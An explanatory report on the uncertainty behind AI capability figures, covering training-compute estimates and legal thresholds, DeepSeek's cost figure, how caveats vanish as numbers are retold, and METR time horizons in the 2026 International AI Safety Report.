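If a model's size and hardware are both secret, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. It plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve for each benchmark, and reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably used. When Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

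Epoch AI used test results to estimate that GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the true value could easily be half or double that. It lists the same figure for Llama 3.1 405B, but that one is based on a published parameter count and dataset size. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave estimates based on test results out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates were derived from those scores.

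Sometimes the only public basis for a compute estimate is a vague statement about cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this to calculate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the number in the estimate column is 3.4 × 10²⁵.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI's database gives each model one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% interval. The table applies all three labels to Epoch's GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

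| Label | Possible error in either direction | Interval around 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ |

In its guide to the database, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, because OpenAI never published the details and the calculation relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. In its separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses different labels and rates GPT-4 "Low-precision", the middle of three grades. All three intervals in the table include the EU threshold, so even the most precise grade would leave it unclear whether GPT-4 exceeds it.

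The labels can also make a figure look less certain than it is. Each label describes the least certain of three entries: compute, parameters and dataset size. A model also gets the "Confident" label when its developer has reported all three, and then the real error is probably far smaller than a factor of three.

GPT-4's training compute figure often appears without a label marking it as an estimate. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper that criticises compute thresholds, lists GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same table as Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10²⁴. Anyone can check the Llama figure by multiplying 6 by 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The GPT-4 figure is given to the same number of digits, so readers have no reason to trust it less.

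The error then carries over to other estimates. Inflection said its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Taking 40% of 2.1 × 10²⁵ gives 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold. If the GPT-4 estimate were 20% higher, the result would be just above it. Epoch AI instead lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵, assuming it used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

Counts of large models are uncertain for the same reason. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. Epoch AI also named 22 models that were probably below the threshold but that it couldn't rule out. Reporting only that "33 models exceed the threshold" leaves out both facts.

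### The legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute because a company can estimate it before a model exists, while capabilities only show up in testing afterwards.

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
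| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer has transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers had to report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

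SB 53's compute threshold covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that cross the threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

### What the European Commission accepts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how companies should estimate their compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They describe the operation count and the chip method and allow any other method, as long as the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The company has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. In its notification, it gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵.

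With a 30% margin, if the reported figure is 2.3, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0, so two significant figures are slightly too precise. But the Commission also receives a description of the method, which readers of a headline don't get.

The margin matters most for models near the 10²⁵ threshold. An estimate of 7.7 × 10²⁴ could be 30% too low, and an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵ could be 30% too high, either of which would put the true figure at about 10²⁵. Between those two values, an estimate that meets the Commission's standard can't show whether a model is above or below the threshold. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list fall in this range. The Commission goes by the estimate itself, so a company notifies it if the estimate reaches the threshold and otherwise keeps monitoring its compute.

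A margin of 30% is realistic for a developer, which has records of its own chips and data. Outsiders usually can't get nearly that close, since even Epoch AI's best label allows for an error of a factor of three. An outside estimate could therefore expose a company that underreported its compute tenfold, but not one that reported 9 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.3 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report the results of both methods so that regulators can look for discrepancies. In their experience, the two usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

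The Commission's examples show how much compute estimates depend on utilisation. The Commission also treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", a classification that brings lighter duties, and it justifies that threshold with estimates for eight models. One is an image generator that took 200,000 chip hours to train. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and got about 10²³ FLOP. At 30%, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, clearly below the threshold.

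Companies also need to know which computing to include. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by an AI model), including text the company throws away. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving this computing out because developers can reuse the data for other models.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the company used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ by the Commission's rule, which puts the model above the threshold, and 6 × 10²⁴ by Erben and colleagues' rule, which puts it below, even though neither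 figure has any measurement error.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for a hard cap on training compute, would include it. A training-compute figure for a distilled model therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes the larger model's training.

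### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of training an AI model comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek multiplied its total chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
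| Final training, including on human preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states its assumption and says that the total covers only the official training of V3. The main exclusion is earlier research and experiments on designs and data. The total also leaves out the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 during the last stage.

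DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip hours are probably accurate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for how training costs grow with model size, and predicts about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3. It predicts a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing. The similar hours suggest that the reported run was large enough to produce the model, but they don't show how many other runs DeepSeek made.

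The weak input is the rental price, a round $2 per chip hour. At $1.50 an hour, the same run would cost $4.2 million, and at $3 it would cost $8.4 million. The $5.576 million estimate has four digits because the number of chip hours does. DeepSeek also trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the rental price is a way to value the work rather than an amount anyone paid. Buying that many chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

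The cost of the excluded research is unknown, but at other companies such research costs much more than the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures of $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training run and $5 billion for all of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If V3's final run made up the same 4% share of DeepSeek's research computing, the total would be about $140 million. DeepSeek may well have spent a smaller share on experiments than OpenAI did, so this only illustrates how much the exclusion could matter.

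By late January 2025, news stories were reporting that DeepSeek had built its AI for less than $6 million, often in articles about R1, the newer model that had made the company famous. The figure covered one training run at an assumed price, but people took it as evidence about the cost of AI in general. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. President Trump said the same day that a Chinese company had come up with a much less expensive method of AI, and called it a wake-up call for American industry.

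Academic writers also failed to mention the exclusions. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives $5.6 million for V3 and $50–100 million for GPT-4, and concludes that V3 was significantly more cost-efficient. It doesn't state which costs DeepSeek excluded or whether the GPT-4 estimate excludes the same ones.

In one case, even the origin of the figure got lost. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper about testing AI research assistants, includes an automated check of the claim that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" chip hours. The checker correctly found that the hours were a thousand times too high, since they would have cost $5.6 billion at $2 an hour. But it also labeled the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek's paper did not report, although that paper gives the figure in a table. The final review upheld the checker's verdict.

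A fairer comparison is between final training runs. At $2 per chip hour, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip hours would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as V3's final run. Llama also took about 12 times as many operations. The two runs therefore cost nearly the same per operation, at $16–17 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek's was cheaper because it needed fewer operations.

That price also fits the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a question-and-answer page that puts the cost of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold at "tens of millions of Euros" and credits Epoch AI. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

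*Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses the chip hours to argue that export controls on chips can't completely stop China from building near-frontier models. Chip hours are better evidence for this than dollars because they don't depend on a rental price, but like the dollar figure, they exclude earlier experiments. If DeepSeek needed many experiments to find its efficient design, those needed chips too, and export controls could have slowed them down.

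### Whether an order of magnitude is enough

One defence of rough compute figures is that a legal threshold only has to pick out the largest training runs, so an estimate within a factor of ten will do. Erben and colleagues make the related point that the AI Act's threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models it misses. The defence works for many models. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, 46 times the EU threshold, so even a tenfold error would leave it well above the threshold. A university project at 10²² FLOP is just as safely below it.

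It fails for models near the 10²⁵ threshold, and there are many of those. Companies catching up with the leaders pass through that level, and companies that want to avoid the extra duties have a reason to stay just below it.

Training compute estimates can also be too imprecise to show which laws apply to a model. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Anywhere in that range, the model is over the EU threshold, but it could be on either side of California's.

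Regulators also need better figures to plan their workload. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ to keep the number manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028, with a median of 81. An office staffed for 81 assessments could have to do nearly twice as many.

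An alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that such a rule would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 models, with an interval of 6 to 35. But an error in the estimate for the largest run would then affect every company. If that run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If Grok 4 actually used half as much, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10²⁵, and every model between the two values would be wrongly excluded.

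Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, which is a larger problem than inexact figures. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where new methods for teaching models to reason could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the earlier stages. Epoch AI calls that tenth a rough estimate. If it is about right, two equally capable models can differ in compute by a factor of ten, the same as the difference between the EU and California thresholds.

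## How caveats are lost as a number is repeated

The people who calculate a score, a time horizon or a compute estimate usually know a good deal about how far to trust it, but most people who read the number later do not. In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipients can't check it, so they have to decide how much to trust the sender.

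Suppose a sales department talks to 40 customers and tells the factory to expect orders for about 10,000 units. The factory manager never hears about the 40 conversations and plans for 10,000. Organisations can't avoid relying on summaries, because nobody has time to read everything, and this gives influence to whoever writes them. A confidence interval reduces the problem. Few readers would go through all the test runs behind a time horizon, but the interval gives them a fair idea of how much to rely on the estimate.

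In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar describe a similar process in science, based on their study of a hormone laboratory in the 1970s. They sort scientists' statements into five types, from open speculation to facts so familiar that nobody states them. A new claim usually comes with qualifiers, as in "Smith's group has reported evidence that the hormone has this structure". As other scientists accept the claim, they stop mentioning the evidence and then Smith, until a textbook simply states that the hormone has this structure. A TU Delft course summary of the book, also titled *Laboratory Life*, describes this as a negotiation that slowly removes the social elements of a statement.

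Dropping a claim's qualifiers is often justified because other laboratories have tested it in the meantime, but an AI capability number can lose its qualifiers in a few days without anyone repeating the test. It then reads like an established fact, although only one group has measured it.

### From report to citation

This table follows an invented result through five retellings.

| Step | Wording | What has gone |
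|---|---|---|
| Report | In March 2026, the preview version of Model X, using web search, answered 62% of 150 chemistry questions correctly (95% interval 54% to 70%) | Nothing yet |
| Abstract | The preview version of Model X, using web search, answered 62% of chemistry questions correctly | The range, the number of questions and the date |
| Chart | A dot labelled "Model X: 62%" | The version and the web search |
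| Social-media post | "Model X now gets 62% in chemistry" | The name of the tester |
| News story | AI can now solve 62% of chemistry problems, according to an industry analyst | The name of the model |
| Citation in 2027 | AI solves 62% of chemistry problems (news story, 2027) | The fact that the test took place in 2026 |

Caveats can be lost without anyone in this chain lying. An abstract has a word limit, and a chart that showed every test condition would be unreadable. The analyst's followers probably know which chart she means. But each writer works from the previous version, so a detail that one leaves out is lost to everyone later in the chain unless somebody goes back to the report. The last version also introduces an error by attaching the wrong year to the result.

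Abstracts can state results less cautiously than the full paper, as well as in less detail. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a language model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually rated the result as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion section. The test covered one model and a few journals from a single publisher, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

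Charts lose information when people copy them, because a screenshot leaves out any interval that appears only when a reader points at a dot.

### Shortening and retelling

A caveat might disappear because there is no room for it, or because the writer never saw it. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) separated the two causes with an experiment on 16 medical abstracts. One worker shortened an abstract of about 2,000 characters to 1,000, the next shortened that summary to 500, and so on down to 64. Other workers went straight from the original abstract to each length. Both groups had the same length limits, so any difference between their summaries came from the retelling.

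The retold summaries stated the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted the study.

Key phrases, which included numbers such as the sample size, became more likely to survive each further step, while whole facts became less likely to. A headline number is probably much like a key phrase because it is short and easy to copy, but explaining what it measures takes a full sentence.

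Workers who knew more about the medical topic preserved more facts when they read the original abstract. For those who read somebody else's summary, knowledge made no significant difference to the facts preserved, perhaps because the summary already contained errors. Similarly, an AI researcher who sees "62% in chemistry" may know that web search can affect the score but have no way to tell whether the model used it.

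Workers who started from the best summary of the previous round preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as those who started from the abstract, although the conclusion still suffered. A careful summary can therefore be a good source for the next writer.

### Press releases

The best evidence on news coverage comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than anything in the paper.

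| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release had it | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger claim about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' own press releases, which scientists normally approve. The study can't prove that the press releases caused it. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could make the same mistake independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, and a second study also found that news stories tended to repeat the exaggeration in them. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner,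 Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from scientific journals. Exaggeration was less common in these than in the universities' releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims.

Press officers may have changed their habits after the first study received wide publicity. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases on correlational studies contained overstated causal claims in 2014 (95% interval 16% to 45%), compared with 13% in 2015 (6% to 25%). The intervals overlap, and the drop may have had other causes.

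### Citations

Academic citation is supposed to preserve the link between a claim and its evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) shows how it can fail. Greenberg studied the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them. He collected all 242 papers that discussed this claim and the 675 citations between them.

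Of the ten most important papers that reported data on the claim, four supported it, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Nobody published a rebuttal of the other six, and most authors didn't cite them.

Review articles made the imbalance worse. A citation path is a chain of papers in which each cites the next. Greenberg counted about 220,000 paths in support of the claim, and 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group. The reviews contained no new data, so their choice of sources shaped what nearly everyone else read.

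Some authors also turned guesses into facts. One paper said that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but dropped the "may", stating that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this claim, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing.

Greenberg chose a single claim he had reason to examine, so his percentages are not typical rates. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on a type of lung surgery, where a paper questioning the operation received only two citations from the studies examined.

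*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* is a closer parallel to AI numbers, because it deals with widely repeated figures about irrigation, food and water. It built networks of 764 documents for the food claim and 2,926 for the water claim, then counted the citation paths that ended in a document that gave no source for the claim or didn't make it. A reader who checks only the first reference may well find the figure there and not discover that the path ends this way.

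### Summaries by language models

Language models now write many of the summaries that repeat numbers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about particular participants into a general statement, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

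In one case, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the comparison and the length of the trial, which correspond to an AI test's settings.

When simply asked to summarize a medical abstract, LLaMA 3.3 introduced a broader claim in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. These rates include some mild changes, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with".

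Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the systems' summaries with experts' summaries of the same medical articles. The models' odds of making a broad claim were 4.85 times the experts' odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The paper's abstract describes the models as "nearly five times more likely" to make one, which is a stronger statement. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' share.

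*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having them rewrite 397 scientific findings. Another model then judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. This judge agreed with the average human rater better than individual raters typically did, but the raters often disagreed with each other, so the percentages are approximate.

When asked to rewrite a finding for a newspaper, five small or mid-sized models changed its certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. Among larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings and raised it in 32%. GPT-5.4 changed 46% but raised only 15%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. The same judge found a change in 24% of human-written news sentences about these findings, although those writers had more context and other aims.

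Repeated paraphrasing made some texts sound more certain than a single paraphrase did. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

Users can't easily fix this with a better prompt. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Belem and colleagues had more success with instructions that included an explicit request to preserve certainty. The share of news rewrites that altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases.

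Evidence on the effect of temperature is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad claims at a temperature of 0, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that controlling temperature reduced errors when models translated a text repeatedly. But Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness made changes in certainty more common. None of these studies covers models released since September 2026, which may do better.

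### The cost in trust

Writers sometimes drop a range on purpose because they fear that readers will trust them less for admitting uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, that tested whether readers do. Some participants read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

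Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number, but the warning lowered it by 0.21. One explanation is that a range tells readers how large the error could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to imagine it.

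Small differences in format affected readers' trust. In the third experiment, which reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000, adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" didn't significantly reduce trust, but adding "±99,000" did, and so did giving the range without the central figure. The word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it also didn't make readers think the number was less certain. A journalist who writes "an estimated 12 hours" therefore probably hasn't conveyed any doubt.

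The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians about equally. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

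Older research was less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, describes a study of environmental risks in which about a third of participants thought a range made the government look less competent. But a small loss of trust in a number can be appropriate, because readers ought to trust an uncertain number less once they see its range.

Experts can have a more principled reason to leave uncertainty out. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that some feel an explicit range would itself be too precise. This concern applies to time horizons, because METR's intervals leave out errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. But without a range, readers have to guess how uncertain the number is, and they know far less about it than the expert does.

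### The cost in attention

Press officers also worry that caution makes a story dull. In the 2014 study of university press releases, exaggerated releases got news coverage somewhat more often than the others (59% against 52% for advice, 57% against 50% for causal claims, and 50% against 43% for claims about humans). None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of 20 points or more. Among the journal press releases, exaggerated causal claims got more coverage than sober ones, but exaggerated advice got less.

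In the 2016 study, only about one in seven press releases across both sets had any caveats. The odds that a news story would include a caveat were more than nine times as high when the press release had one. Press releases received similar news coverage with and without caveats, although only 29 of those that gave explicit advice had a caveat about it.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. For about half of the releases, chosen at random, the researchers tried to make sure the text stated whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices were free to refuse, and accepted 66 of the 111 statements the researchers proposed. Another 48 releases already had such a statement.

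News outlets covered 53% of the press releases in the groups assigned a statement and 56% of the others, so any loss of coverage was probably small. The statement or caveat appeared in 15% of news stories from the first set and 10% from the second, which is not a significant difference. Refusals and the caveats that press officers added on their own had made the two sets more alike.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared press releases by what they finally contained. A caveat or similar statement appeared in 20% of news stories when the press release had one and in practically none when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, but most journalists probably had nowhere else to find the caveat. Putting a caveat in the press release seems almost necessary for getting it into the news, though most stories still leave it out.

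### How far this applies to AI numbers

None of these studies measured how often AI numbers are repeated without their ranges. The health studies mostly tracked wording, such as "causes" in place of "is linked to", and their percentages can't serve as estimates for benchmark scores or time horizons. But the causes they identified are more general, since writers on AI also work from summaries, have little space and rarely check the original.

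AI companies' announcements probably matter even more than university press releases, which usually accompany a peer-reviewed paper that a careful journalist can read. Companies often publish benchmark scores first in the announcement itself, so if it has no error bars, as with GPT-6 Astra, journalists have no range to report.

The results of the trust experiments may apply fairly well to AI figures, even though AI ranges are often very wide. Readers didn't lose significant trust in an unemployment figure with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, where the top is about 13 times the bottom. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is almost as wide by that ratio. However, the unemployment part of the experiment had only about 150 people per format, and readers may be less forgiving of an unfamiliar measure from an organisation they don't know.

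The biggest difference is that a new model or test can replace an AI number within months, while the citations Greenberg studied built up over more than a decade. Errors therefore have less time to spread through long chains of citations, and the date and version matter much more than in most health research.

Suppose someone reads in February 2027 that "AI has a time horizon of 12 hours", a year after METR published that estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will have reached about 120 hours, ten times the quoted figure and well above the top of METR's original interval. Leaving out the date would then mislead the reader more than leaving out the interval. Naming the model would prevent most of the confusion, but a named model's figure can also change, as GPT-5's did in January 2026.

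## Capability numbers in policy documents

Officials who cite a capability number usually work from somebody else's summary rather than the original source. Leaving out a detail does harm only if it would have changed a reader's conclusion, and that varies a good deal between numbers.

### Half an hour or several hours

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on February 3, 2026. World leaders asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to get shared evidence for their decisions. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations.

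The figures for AI agents come from METR's original time-horizon study. In the section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems succeed 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 25 minutes. In the next section, they give 30 minutes for the 80% level. They add there that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings, and that the test tasks are tidier than real software work.

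A busy reader may read only the one-page list of key developments near the front. According to that list, agents can now "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The half hour is evidently the 80% figure, but the list replaces the percentage with the word "reliably".

Few people would call an agent reliable if it failed one task in five. If an office needs five such tasks all done correctly, the agent will succeed only about one time in three, assuming the failures are independent. The length of task a model can do "reliably" depends heavily on the success rate required. By METR's formula, a model that succeeds 50% of the time at 138 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes would reach 90% on tasks of about 9 minutes, 95% on tasks of under 4 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. These extrapolations are rough because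 they depend on the shape of the curve, but all three lengths are far below half an hour.

The word "some" makes the sentence partly defensible. Read literally, it means only that agents nearly always finish certain half-hour tasks, which is true. But the same is true of much longer tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, so on this reading half an hour isn't a limit on what agents can reliably do.

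The Safety Report's press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), came out the same day with a different figure. It stated that AI systems could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". This fits the 50% figure, and the half hour fits the 80% figure. But neither the list nor the press release gives a success rate, so someone who reads both can't tell that they agree.

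Journalists then picked different parts to report. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* repeated the half-hour claim without "reliably" or "some". Leaving out "reliably" removed an overstatement, but without "some" the claim seems to cover half-hour programming tasks in general, which is also an overstatement.

The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* used the projection instead, reporting that the length of certain software tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months and that AI would therefore be able to do tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. It left out the 80% success rate but quoted the conclusion that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible".

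| Text | Task length | Success rate | Limits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, current capabilities | just over 2 hours; 25 minutes | 50%; 80% | Reliable automation of long tasks is infeasible for now |
| Safety Report, capabilities by 2030 | 30 minutes | 80% | Probably too low for many professional uses |
| Safety Report, key developments | about half an hour | "reliably" | "Some" tasks; systems still fail at some simple ones |
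| Press release | "multiple hours" | none | "Some" tasks; systems still fail at some simple ones |
| Briefly | about 30 minutes | none | none in the sentence |
| Irish Examiner | several hours by 2027, several days by 2030 | none | Reliable automation of long tasks is infeasible for now |

Leaving out the percentage matters little for the broad question of whether agents can take over long projects without supervision. Bengio and colleagues answer that question in plain words, and the Irish Examiner repeated their answer. The omission matters a lot to a manager deciding how closely to check an agent's half-hour jobs. A manager who reads "reliably" could conclude that occasional checks are enough, but with an 80% success rate somebody should look at every result.

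Lack of space hardly justifies omitting the success rate, because "about 80% of the time" is only four words longer than "reliably". The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, includes the rate in a similar claim, stating that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with below 5% two years earlier.

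### A figure overtaken before publication

METR revised its time horizons five days before the Safety Report came out. The report's "just over two hours" matches METR's old estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5, which the revision raised to 214. GPT-5 was also no longer the strongest model on METR's list, which now had Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

When the Safety Report described the length of tasks "the most capable systems" could complete half the time, the best available estimate was more than five hours. METR's post doesn't give revised 80% horizons, so we can't tell from it how far the Safety Report's half-hour figure should have moved. But later that month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1.2 hours, more than double that figure.

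The writers can't fairly be blamed for missing a revision five days before publication. Their drafts went through outside specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups, and they acknowledge that any such review is a snapshot of a fast-moving field. But they could have named GPT-5 so that later readers would know which model the number described. "The most capable systems" refers to a different model after every major release.

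The doubling time matters more. METR's revision left the long-run trend at 196 days, so the Safety Report's seven months was still a fair description of 2019 to 2025. But for models released since 2023, the new estimate was 131 days. A time horizon of 30 minutes in February 2026 would grow to about 52 hours (six or seven working days) by the start of 2030 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 970 hours (roughly half a working year) if it doubled every 131 days.

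A government would plan quite differently for AI that can do a few days' work in 2030 than for AI that can do half a year's work. METR's 131-day doubling time is for the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success, but the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% success time horizons since late 2024.

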